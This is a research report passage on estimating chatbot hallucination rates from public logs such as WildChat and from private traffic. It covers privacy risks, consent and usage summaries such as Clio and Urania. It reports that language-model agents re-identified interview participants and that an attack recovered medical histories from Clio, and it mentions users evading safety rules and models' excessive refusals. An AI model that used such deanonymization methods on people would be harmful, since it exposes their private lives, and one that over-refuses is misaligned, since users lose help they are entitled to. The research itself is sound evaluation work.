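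*Would this change your answer?* also fills a gap in WildChat by adding transcripts with tool use or special instructions from three other public datasets. The researchers then have to choose how much of the test involves tools. That share strongly affects the overall hallucination rate, and it can't be determined from WildChat.

OpenAI's comparison can't show how well WildChat represents work with uploaded files, because the private sample excluded conversations with attachments.

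### Comparing fifteen models from four companies

AI companies can't share private conversations with one another, but anyone can send the same WildChat prompts to every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained behaviour it considered misaligned and gave a short reason. The researchers didn't give it a list of faults to look for, because companies disagree about what a model should refuse to do.

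Using an OpenAI model as the judge could favour OpenAI's own models. The judge and those models follow similar policies, so it may grade their refusals as sensible and another company's as faults. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge the risk of the judge "marking its own homework". When they repeated the grading with o3, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the judge's preferences. Repeating the grading with judges from the other companies would be a better check.

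Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, provides some outside evidence. One model plays the user and tries to provoke misbehaviour, and another judges the result. In January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic published a chart of these scores in *Alignment is not solved*, calling the method "very imperfect" but the best available measure of alignment. Eleven models appear in both comparisons, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. If OpenAI's judge had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, they should have ranked higher than in Anthropic's chart. The rankings are similar enough that favouritism probably didn't determine the order of these 11 models, but it could still have exaggerated or hidden the size of the gaps between them.

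The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because newer models generally scored better on both tests, and any two tests on which models improve over time will produce similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in Leike's chart from their release dates.

These rankings reflect more than hallucination, because the judge's overall verdict also covers excessive refusals and ignored instructions. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults, including hallucination and poor handling of uncertainty, may drive both sets of scores. The comparison with production traffic covered only OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues caution that because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models, it may predict the behavior of their successors better than that of Claude or Gemini.

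### Whether the result applies to ordinary factual errors

OpenAI didn't track honest factual mistakes in this test, so any conclusion about them is an inference. If WildChat were as accurate for these mistakes as for the average category, a true major-error rate of 5% could appear as about 2% or 12%. Such an estimate would show roughly how serious the problem was, but it would be far too imprecise to confirm the fall from 7.3% to 5.8% that OpenAI's December 2025 tests found between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, unless the WildChat estimates for both models were wrong by about the same factor.

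WildChat should work better for factual errors than for the agentic categories, because much of the log is ordinary questions and answers, and outsiders can check the answers without seeing the model's reasoning. Factual errors are also common enough that a few thousand conversations would give a fairly precise rate for WildChat itself.

Factual errors probably depend more on the subject than many other faults do. Current models have been trained on years of text about the films, software and news that people discussed in 2023, but today's users also ask about things that happened last week. WildChat prompts are public, and developers often train models on real users' prompts, so a model may have been trained on the test prompts. Both problems would make the measured hallucination rate too low.

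No one appears to have published an independent replication of OpenAI's comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the WildChat predictions as weaker but still useful, though it only reports OpenAI's results. The closest independent check is by Hicke and Tomlinson, who conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use. They compared what people asked rather than how often models erred, so their conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's moderate correlation. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also accepts that WildChat is unrepresentative, but considers it probably the best public dataset.

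Outsiders could replay WildChat and compare the results with the production rates OpenAI has published, but they can't measure those rates without the private traffic. OpenAI could extend the test to hallucination by running its factuality grader on replayed WildChat conversations and on ChatGPT traffic from the same model. Other companies could do the same with their own traffic, which would show whether WildChat works for models OpenAI didn't build.

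## What de-identified chat logs still reveal, and who agreed to their use

Anyone can download WildChat, while OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's traffic private, but in both cases software removes names, contact details and other obvious identifiers before researchers analyse the conversations. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much such text still reveals. They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, then deleted the messages in which donors described themselves. A language model could usually infer a donor's country from the remaining messages and, less reliably, their gender.

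### What a model inferred about the donors

The donated histories contained 1,242,109 messages. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, flagged 34.5% of them as containing personal information. Work and education accounted for 25% of the flagged messages, lifestyle for 19% and state of mind for 12%. Only 1.5% were mainly about age and 0.3% about gender. The median donor revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

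The 34.5% probably includes many messages that revealed little. The model that sorted the messages had instructions to assume users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. A student who asked about diabetes for an essay could therefore count as someone disclosing a diagnosis.

For the inference test, Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which donors stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They also dropped donors with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 people. The same Llama model then read each person's remaining messages and guessed three attributes. The table gives its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's guesses for a group that were right with the share of the group's members it found. The last two columns are calculated from the results for each group.

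| Attribute | F1, Llama | F1, simpler statistical model | Llama's guesses that were right | Right if always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 52% | 40% |

Only the country result is strong. About two thirds of the donors were men, so always guessing "male" would have been right 66% of the time. Llama barely beat the simpler model at predicting age.

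Llama's accuracy varied by group. It correctly identified 89% of the men as male but only 50% of the women as female. It placed 95% of Indian donors in the right country, compared with 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its explanations often treated technical questions as evidence that the user was male or Western, and fluent English as evidence that the user was American.

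Zaman and Garimella say that the model misread a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis as American or British. Those shares seem too high. The model missed about 140 people from the two countries, but in the run they give counts for, it named the United States or Britain only 113 times across all four countries. It probably mistook some Pakistanis for Indians.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the text still contained place names. The introduction says software removed named people, places and organisations, but the methods section says the researchers used it only to audit disclosures, and only in English. If messages still mentioned Lagos or Karachi, the country result is much less surprising, and a dataset without place names would reveal less.

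When the model settled on the right country or gender, the median donor's first 5% of messages was enough. Donors wrote at most about 1,200 messages each on average, so 5% is up to about 60 messages. A benchmark with one prompt per person gives an attacker much less text from each person than WildChat, where a scrambled IP address links conversations that probably came from the same user.

Testers also need those links to limit how much one heavy user affects the hallucination rate. They can apply the limit first and then publish the chosen prompts without the links.

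### From clues to names

A man's job, his employer's line of business and a project he finished last spring might together identify him, even if knowing only that he is a man in India wouldn't. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify people from such details in 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after redacting some details. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist mentioned at least one published work. A model with web search found the work in six of those cases, and some of the works were theses with a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

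In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews in the same release and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. More participants could be identifiable, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of them to check against.

To get around this, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit. The five strongest setups identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models could name 15% to 28% without searching the web. In a sample of interviews that models had identified, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% after names and other entities were masked.

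These people had all put information about themselves online, so the 47% rate would be too high for ordinary chatbot users. The interviewers also asked people to describe their work, which users do only when a task calls for it. The 3.4% rate from real interviews is a more relevant starting point for chat logs, though a long chat history could easily reveal more than a single interview does.

### How well automatic removal works

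WildChat's creators removed personal details with Presidio, a rule-based Microsoft program. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector on 5,000 of the de-identified English conversations, one per IP address, and it detected personal information in more than 70% of the users' queries. Separately, they used GPT-4 and found that almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

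Most of the detections behind the 70% figure were names of people and organisations, and many of the names came from stories. The detector also mistook some computer code for web addresses, so the figure doesn't mean that most WildChat users are identifiable. But Presidio had missed some serious cases, including a real passport number and apparently working access keys for online services.

Some messages are revealing even though they contain no standard identifiers. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) collected 166 messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which users disclosed something about themselves. A recent NVIDIA detector found no identifiers in some of them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes the same difficulty with chats that participants had agreed might be shared. The researchers could easily replace an address with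 a placeholder, but not disguise a career history that gave the year of a promotion, a popular online course during the pandemic and a later move into industry.

Human reviewers catch some of what software misses. For *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from real chat transcripts, eight researchers read the candidate excerpts after Presidio had processed them and removed the identifiers it had left. Manual review is practical for a small test set. At two minutes per conversation, reviewing 500 conversations would take about 17 hours, and reviewing a million would take more than 33,000 hours.

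### What users agreed to

| Source of prompts | What users agreed to | Withdrawal after release |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Making a chat public through a link | Can't reach copies that others have downloaded |
| WildChat | An agreement covering collection, use and sharing, in return for free access | Can't reach copies that others have downloaded |
| ChatGPT traffic | A setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models | No public copies to recall, because OpenAI publishes only totals and rates |

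Someone who used ShareGPT to show a friend a funny answer chose to make the chat public, but probably didn't expect it to become test data. Mireshghallah and colleagues go further and say that ShareGPT's data collection lacked user consent. ShareChat has a similar problem because it gathers links that people created for their own reasons. Yan and colleagues dropped conversations in languages that their privacy software couldn't handle, but other researchers can still access the original links to those chats.

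WildChat's agreement is the clearest of the three about publication. Its users didn't have to create an account, which protects their privacy but makes it harder to withdraw their chats. Someone who wanted a chat deleted two years later would have to show that it was theirs, perhaps from an IP address they no longer use. Deleting it from WildChat might still leave a copy in other collections, such as ShareLM.

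The ChatGPT setting has a broad purpose, and a user who leaves it on may never have thought about hallucination tests. OpenAI says it automatically removed identifiers from the conversations it replayed and reported only aggregate findings. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to a conversation already in the sample if the user later turns the setting off.

Clear terms don't guarantee that people understand the risk. When Li told Anthropic about the scientists, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." But the script for one group of interviews included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be personally attributed to them, which a participant could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity. ShareLM's 24-hour delay before uploading is a better safeguard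 in one respect, because volunteers can reread what they wrote and delete it before anyone else has a copy.

### How refusals skew the sample

If a share *r* of users refuse to let a company use their chats, and they would have met a hallucination rate of $H_r$ compared with $H_a$ for those who allow it, the measured rate is too low by

$$r\,(H_r - H_a)$$

The share of users who refuse limits how much leaving them out can change the measured error rate. Suppose 30% of users refuse, and 15% of their prompts are about health, compared with 5% of everyone else's. If the model errs on 10% of health questions and 4% of other requests, its error rate is 4.9% for users who refuse and 4.3% for everyone else. Leaving out those who refuse lowers the measured rate by only 0.18 percentage points. For the measured rate to fall by a full point, the error rate for users who refuse would have to be more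 than three points higher than for everyone else.

Missing kinds of use can matter more than individual refusals. OpenAI's replay sample, for example, left out conversations with attached files, whoever had them.

WildChat's requirement that users accept publication may have attracted some sensitive requests and discouraged others. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that people used WildChat for erotic stories and attempts to get around safety rules because the requests couldn't be traced to their own OpenAI accounts. The direction of the bias therefore probably differs by subject, since people have good reason to keep medical questions out of a public log but also have a reason to use one for requests that might get their own accounts banned.

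### People who never used the chatbot

Users' consent doesn't cover the other people they write about. Mireshghallah and colleagues printed altered examples from WildChat, including a business email about a price that a named person had accepted and a recommendation letter with a student's mark. Another user asked whether it was wrong to have stopped texting a girlfriend who posted a video with another boy. None of the people described had a chance to refuse, and most will never know that these conversations exist.

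Personal details can enter chat logs when users paste in documents about other people for translation or editing. Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal information in 48% of translation requests. They call this unexpectedly high, but it is lower than the more than 70% they report for all queries, so one figure may use a narrower definition.

Tests that extract only names, such as WildHallucinations, avoid publishing these private details. But they still publish the names, without the context that would show whether the user was asking about a politician or complaining about a neighbour. WildHallucinations kept only unambiguous names with usable web pages, which probably removed most private individuals. It could still include a dentist or local teacher who has a page on their workplace's website.

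The test then asks models to write a paragraph about each person. People are the hardest subject for most models, so the answers contain many false statements about real people. This does little harm if the answers stay with the researchers, but publishing them could spread the false statements.

A tester could include only people who have a Wikipedia page, but this would make the test easier, because models did worse on names without one. Alternatively, the tester could publish the names of places, companies and products, keep the names of people private, and report the two error rates separately.

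### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, applies to personal data, including data about people who are only mentioned in a chat. Article 5 requires organisations to collect such data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. It treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. Companies can also rely on legal grounds other than consent.

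The regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, information is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Zaman and Garimella describe the recital more narrowly, as a rule about removing identifiers. Replacing a name with a code doesn't make data anonymous if someone can use other information to reverse it. Li's four-minute searches are directly relevant because they make identification quick enough to be likely. The demographic guesses matter less for this test unless they help to single someone out.

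A US copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers has shown that a court can override a company's usual limits on storing and sharing chats. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

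In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified consumer chat logs. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the logs date from December 2022 to November 2024 and are covered by a strict confidentiality order. The firm lists temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats as excluded, but not chats from users who had opted out of having them used to improve models, so opting out may not have kept those chats out of the sample.

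OpenAI objected in a December 2025 memorandum, partly on privacy grounds. It had proposed to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He did so partly because users had submitted their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

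In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence. At the start of November, the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of it without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

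These orders let the parties use the logs as evidence. They don't give outside researchers access for hallucination tests.

### Publishing prompts or protecting users

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders find faults that the original researchers missed. Because WildChat is public, Hicke and Tomlinson could identify its repeated templates, and Mireshghallah and colleagues could find the passport number and warn WildChat's maintainers. Nobody outside OpenAI can look for similar problems in the prompts behind its production tests. Readers had to rely on Williams and colleagues to catch their own mistake in the figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts.

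A leaked medical question can harm someone permanently, and better search tools may eventually identify people who can't be identified today. Published prompts also become less useful as developers train on them and the questions go out of date. Publishing every conversation behind a test is therefore hard to justify when a smaller, carefully reviewed set would let others check most of the method.

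Controlled access would let approved researchers inspect prompts but not download them. Zaman and Garimella recommend it, along with contracts that forbid re-identification and regular tests of what a model can infer. They use a strict version themselves, keeping the donated histories within their own team, so outsiders can't check whether place names were left in. A company could instead give access to a few independent auditors, but readers would have to trust them, and the company might choose which logs the auditors saw. The publishers in the copyright case opposed OpenAI's search proposal over a similar kind of control.

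**Removing or rewording details** keeps more of the test public. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looked for the least personal detail that WildChat prompts needed to get a useful answer. With GPT-4.1-nano, it could remove 135 of 152 names and make six vaguer, leaving 11 unchanged. It could remove a smaller share of ages, 14 of 22. This suggests that many prompts would still get useful answers after redaction, but those answers may not contain the same errors. For example, a model that correctly states the rent law in Glasgow may invent one for "a city in Scotland".

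In Wen and Li's tests, replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. But changing the city or the year in a hallucination test prompt can also change the right answer, so the tester would have to grade the new prompt from scratch. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which built a dataset of people's preferences between answers, withheld items when removing personal details would have changed the basis for the preference. Testers could do the same, but they would lose some of the most personal questions and should report how many.

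Publishing only the last message reveals less about the user, but it can make the request unclear. Tannenbaum found that the last message explicitly depended on earlier ones, or left out a firm requirement such as a budget, in 46.3% of commercial conversations and 33.7% of those from PRISM.

Aggregate reporting protects users best, because a hallucination rate reveals almost nothing about any one person, but it also gives outsiders the least to check. Companies could make these rates more informative with little loss of privacy by adding the number of prompts, their dates and languages, the exclusion rules and the error rate for each broad subject. They would need to merge very small groups, since a rate for three people in one town could reveal something about them. Systems such as Anthropic's Clio can also summarise what people ask about without publishing their messages.

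A company can combine aggregate results from private traffic with a public test that others can repeat. OpenAI did this using WildChat for the public test, although the public prompts gave less accurate estimates than recent private traffic.

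## Usage summaries that replace raw conversations

Testers can learn how common each kind of request is from a summary of private traffic, which exposes far less than the messages themselves. Anthropic and Google have both built systems that write such summaries. Testers could use the summaries to write realistic prompts or to correct the mix of topics in a public log, but they would still have to grade answers to measure error rates.

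### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies what people ask its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. Clio works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and records attributes such as the language and the user's request. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each description of a request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups nearby embeddings into clusters.
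3. Claude reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a Claude model removes any whose summary could still identify a person or small group.
5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from thousands of narrow ones to a few dozen broad ones.

For example, a WildChat user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a cluster about social media captions, within a broader group about social media content and a still broader one about digital marketing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that sorting 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

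### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 model-written conversations about 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% under the right topic. On a similar set about 18 harmful topics, it placed 84% correctly. Both tests were easier than real use, because the researchers gave Clio the correct broad topics instead of having it find them, and a model had written each conversation to fit one topic.

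When reviewers checked Clio's summaries of 100 random Claude conversations, 93% were accurate, and the main fault was leaving out some requests in long conversations. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, as *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes. Anthropic estimates in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the system assigns each conversation to only one cluster. If someone edits a cover letter and then asks about visa rules, the visa question may not be counted.

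Cluster sizes are also unstable. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small changes in how Claude words its descriptions can split one topic across several clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to see what each category contains.

Anthropic's guidance gives good reasons not to replace the separate test with a Clio report on how often Claude hallucinated. When asked to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. The cluster titles can then make the fault sound even worse, for instance by labelling a correct answer "overconfidence" because it lacked hedging. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgments about Claude's behaviour. Claude also works from the conversation alone, so it could easily miss a plausible but false date.

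### Privacy tests and a remaining attack

An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and none of the final cluster summaries. It correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, but it was also a prompted model, so it may have missed the same kinds of private information as the models that wrote the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated.

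For the 2026 programme, Anthropic also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. They argue that the audit doesn't rule out such attacks.

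### What differential privacy adds and what it costs

Clio's protections depend on models following their instructions, so nobody can prove how much a cluster summary might reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a Google system with a mathematical limit called *differential privacy*. Suppose the data includes one person's question about a rare illness. Removing that conversation may change the probability of any published result only by a limited amount. For any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results *E*, the system *M* must satisfy

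$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows a small additional increase in the probability. When δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 lets the probability rise by at most 11%, while an ε of 5 lets it rise by up to a factor of 148.

Urania meets this limit by adding random noise and restricting what the final model receives. It adds noise when it finds the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster's summary using only the top keywords. The limit therefore holds even if a model fails to follow an instruction to leave out private details.

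The limit applies to each conversation rather than each user, so the guaranteed ε is ten times as large for someone who contributed ten conversations. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

The Urania paper compares Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table shows how many of the copy's topics Urania recovered. The total ε is the sum of the settings for the centres, sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

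| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. An ε of 17 permits a factor of about 24 million, which guarantees almost nothing, though actual leakage may be far below that limit. In these tests, Urania kept most topics only when its formal protection was very weak.

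Model graders preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. A hallucination tester can't infer from this preference that the summaries cover all the topics, because a summary can describe its own cluster well while other topics are missing. Noise can also create a topic, because Urania gives random keywords to an empty cluster that passes the size threshold by chance.

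Liu and colleagues blame much of the loss on the search for cluster centres. Counting causes much less. They used an ε of 1 for cluster sizes, which adds noise of about one conversation on average, so a topic with 1,000 conversations might appear to have 999 or 1,001. A company that published only the shares of a few dozen fixed topics could therefore offer differential privacy with almost no loss of accuracy.

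Combinations of attributes are harder to summarize. *SHIP* (2026), which uses Urania as a baseline, notes that earlier work mostly releases a separate noisy count for each attribute. A tester might learn the shares of medical questions and Hindi conversations, but not how many medical questions were in Hindi. Google has used Urania in practice, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to people's requests for AI-generated images.

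### Private traffic compared with WildChat

The best-known usage study is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans, and software sorted them without researchers reading any messages. The ChatGPT shares in the table come from United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. For WildChat, Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots* gives the results of a Washington Post analysis of 458 random queries. The Claude figures come from Willison's post *Clio* and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, the company's latest.

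| Conversations | Largest categories |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing 24% |
| Claude, October 2024 | Web and mobile apps 10.4%, content creation 9.2%, academic research and writing 7.2% |
| Claude, June 2026 report | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| WildChat | Creative writing and roleplay 21%, homework 18%, search and other inquiries 17%, work 15%, coding 7% |

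The rows use different categories, so they can be compared only roughly. A homework question in WildChat could count as guidance, information or writing under OpenAI's scheme. The June 2026 report sorts Claude conversations by what Claude produced rather than by subject, and it covers both ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

Analyses of the same log can report different usage shares. The Post put coding at 7% of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson at 14.5% among less active users, and Tamkin and colleagues at 15% to 25% across WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Sampling error in the Post's 458 queries could explain a difference of about two points, but not a gap this large. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a small share of ChatGPT use. Another paper with nearly the same title, *How people use ChatGPT*, calculates that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven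 times compared with a broader sample.

Information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use over the period studied. By another classification, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to do a task, and 11% were mainly self-expression. But Hicke and Tomlinson found that factual lookups became less common in WildChat, so an unadjusted sample from it may understate how often ordinary users encounter factual errors.

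The date of a sample also affects its mix of conversations. In the June report, personal use rose from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a single week of traffic. A hallucination test drawn from one week in April could contain a far higher share of tax questions than a full year of conversations would.

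None of these shares is exact. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the 2025 study checked its classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations, and that people labelling the topics had a kappa of 0.46, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Results on WildChat also may not carry over to other traffic. Anthropic's outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, and some that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual and creative.

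### Writing prompts to match the summary

Suppose a summary lists tenancy law as the topic of 3% of conversations. A tester who wants 1,000 prompts could have a model write 30 tenancy questions, then do the same for every other cluster. The tester could prepare reference answers in advance and publish the whole test without exposing anyone's messages.

Anthropic has used a similar method for training. In a video that Willison quotes, staff explain that when Clio shows that Claude refuses too often on a harmless topic, the company hires people to write new examples about it and generates synthetic ones, rather than using the original conversations. But none of these papers and usage reports includes a hallucination test built from its summaries.

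Such a test would lose much of what makes real prompts difficult. Tamkin and colleagues print several WildChat messages alongside the clusters Clio gave them:

| What the user wrote | Clio's narrowest cluster | What the cluster leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Why a crew in the Roblox game Jailbreak would want ranked matches while top crews are online | Competitive gaming strategies and rankings | The game and its rules |
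| "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm" | Technical guidance on large language models | The odd phrasing and the exact command |
| A multiple-choice question about the American colonists, printed without its options | Multiple-choice questions on history and politics | The missing options |

A synthetic gaming question might be about how to climb the rankings in competitive games, which a model can answer safely in general terms. The original is about one game, so a model that doesn't know its rules may invent some. The original history question is missing its answer options, so a model should ask for them but might make them up. A model that writes a new question for that cluster will probably include four options, so the new question won't test whether a model makes up missing ones.

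Like topic extraction, this method is likely to lose users' false premises, because a model usually bases its questions on claims it would rate as true. It will also tend to mention films, laws and products that appear in its training data, and questions about these may be easier for the tested model too. The tester could add false premises, but a topic summary doesn't show how many to add.

Earlier messages and pasted documents are missing for the same reason. A company could recover some of this information by counting more attributes, such as conversation length or whether the user pasted a document, and the tester could then match those shares too. The summaries may still represent sensitive subjects poorly. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Clio scored lower on harmful topics partly because the models that wrote the artificial conversations were evasive.

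A tester could use WildChat to measure the total loss by summarising the log, writing synthetic prompts from the clusters, and comparing a model's error rate on those prompts with its rate on the original messages. A company could do the same with private traffic and publish only the two rates for each topic.

### Reweighting a public log

Reweighting keeps the users' own words and changes only how much each answer counts. The weight for a topic is its share of private traffic divided by its share of the log. In this invented example, the log has too much coding and too few factual questions:

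| Topic | Error rate | Share of log | Share of traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Factual questions | 12% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Writing | 2% | 40% | 40% | 1 |

The log's error rate is 1.2 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 4.4% by the weighted sum used throughout. It is 0.3 + 6.0 + 0.8 = 7.1% with the traffic shares.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few answers. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, where each *w* is the weight of one answer:

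$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

For 1,000 answers, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 25 + 1,250 + 400 = 1,675. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,675, or about 597, which is 60% of the original.

Even 60% is too high here, because the formula assumes that every topic's results vary equally, while errors are most common on factual questions, which also have the largest weight. The standard error of the 7.1% rate is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 answers sampled randomly from the traffic. About 470 random answers would be as precise as the 1,000 reweighted ones.

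A tester with a large log can avoid this loss by choosing the right mix of prompts before grading. WildChat has far more conversations than anyone will grade, so the tester could pick 100 coding requests, 500 factual questions and 400 writing requests and weight them equally. Weights are more useful when someone has already graded the answers.

The log and the traffic need the same topic labels. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) show that outsiders can apply OpenAI's labels. They used OpenAI's published definitions and instructions to sort 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The log and the traffic should also be counted in the same unit. To save money, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled whole conversations rather than every user message. Labelling every message would give long conversations more weight, so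 a tester who grades one answer per conversation should look for topic shares measured by conversation.

Small errors in the shares change the overall rate only slightly. If factual questions were really 45% of traffic and coding 15%, the rate would be 6.65% instead of 7.1%. Imprecise labels are therefore tolerable as long as error rates don't differ too widely between topics.

### What weights can't repair

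Reweighting assumes that factual questions in the log are as hard as those in private traffic. Suppose that 80% of the factual questions in the log are about well-known subjects, with a 9% error rate, and 20% are about obscure ones, with a 24% error rate, which gives the 12% in the example. If half the factual questions in private traffic are about obscure subjects, the error rate on factual questions there is 16.5% and the overall rate is 9.35%, but the reweighted estimate would still be 7.1%.

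Broad categories make this problem likely. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that OpenAI's "Seeking Information" category covers symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions. When they clustered each country's conversations separately, they found uses that OpenAI's categories had obscured, including health questions in India and Brazil, current affairs in Nigeria, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. A model's error rate could easily differ across these uses. Narrower categories would help, but the company would have to publish each category's share of usage, and the log would need enough examples of each.

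A topic missing from the log has no answers to reweight. If the example's traffic shares describe only 90% of private traffic, and the other 10% is questions about uploaded files, which the log doesn't contain, then the known topics contribute 0.9 × 7.1% = 6.4 percentage points. The overall rate could be from 6.4% to 16.4%, depending on how the model handles files. To narrow that range, the tester would have to collect or write prompts about files and grade the answers separately. WildChat has a similar gap for the long tasks that people now give to AI agents.
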